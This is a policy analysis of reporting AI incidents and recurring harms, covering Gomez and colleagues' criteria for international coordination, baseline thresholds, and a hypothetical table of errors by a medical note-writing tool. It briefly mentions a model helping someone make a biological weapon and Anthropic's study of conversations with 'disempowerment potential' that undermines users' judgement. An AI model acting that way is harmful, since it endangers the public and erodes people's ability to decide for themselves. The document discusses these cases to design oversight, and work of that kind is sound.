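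Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination, those that other countries should hear about, and those that need no international response. Some events would qualify immediately, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, even if nobody has been hurt. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox. Other incidents generally have to be severe and spread across borders to qualify. Related incidents can count together.

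When the researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for international coordination, including the sexualised images that Grok's users made. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the researchers judged the whole set to be 4 or 5. This result depends heavily on judgement. The criteria require level 4, and the paper also reports that the Grok case reached only level 3 in every category of harm when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions. The researchers designed the criteria and chose the incidents themselves, so the exercise illustrates the criteria more than it tests how well other people could use them.

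A harm that is endemic in many countries would always meet the test for crossing borders, so it would trigger alerts constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding instead to abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks track fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance.

Whether authorities respond to a growing harm can depend on the baseline they use. Suppose a harm affects 20 people per million users, and authorities will act if the rate rises by more than half. If it grows by 25% a year, it will reach 25, then 31, then 39. Each yearly rise is too small to trigger a response, even though the rate nearly doubles in three years. If authorities instead measured the rise from the original 20, they would act in the second year, when the rate passes 30. A fixed baseline would still allow the harm to continue at its starting level, so authorities also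 need a ceiling based on how much harm they are willing to tolerate.

### What a rule for recurring harms would need

In a hypothetical quarterly return, a company whose AI tool writes up doctors' consultations lists errors that have not seriously harmed anyone. A rule that requires reports only of severe events would not cover any of these errors.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 2 million | 3 million |
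| False entries: invented drug use | 30 | 9 |
| False entries: wrong medication | 8 | 33 |
| False entries: other | 2 | 24 |
| All false entries | 40 | 66 |
| False entries per million consultations | 20 | 22 |

The company may have reduced the error it knew about, but other errors have increased by more. The 24 entries under "other" also need a closer look. A regulator could learn this from a single page, but only if the law required several things that the rules above mostly do not.

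Without exposure data, such as the number of consultations, the rise from 40 to 66 would look much worse than it is. Companies often treat usage figures as commercial secrets, so a regulator might have to accept broad ranges or keep exact numbers confidential. The regulator should also choose the unit of usage, since a company could otherwise pick the one that made its product look safest. There may be no usage figures for downloaded models.

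Compiling periodic totals by harm class would take staff time, which small firms have least of, so a law could exempt firms below a certain number of users. A bigger objection is that the companies that look hardest for errors will report the most. Each company should therefore also state how many records it checked and how it chose them. Some totals would have to come from outside the company. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers can often see dangerous behaviour but not its consequences, while those who see the injury can't see what the system did. Hospitals, for example, may know more than the company about injuries caused by errors in medical notes.

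OpenAI publishes estimates of users at risk of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to undermine people's ability to judge and act for themselves, and found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000. The two categories overlap, but their definitions differ, so nobody can add or compare the figures. Agreeing on a shared definition would take time, and one fixed in law could soon be out of date. Defining the harm by its effect would help keep the definition current. For example, since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whatever tool or technique produces them. Regulators could keep more detailed definitions in guidance, which is easier to revise, and apply the old and new versions side by side after each change.

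**Access for outside analysts.** Someone other than the company and its regulator should be able to check the totals, because both may prefer good news. But reports can contain medical details, trade secrets or instructions for getting around a safeguard, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A regulator could publish the totals and let approved researchers examine a sample of the reports on the regulator's computers. It would have to pay for staff, security and someone to check the researchers' results for confidential information before release.
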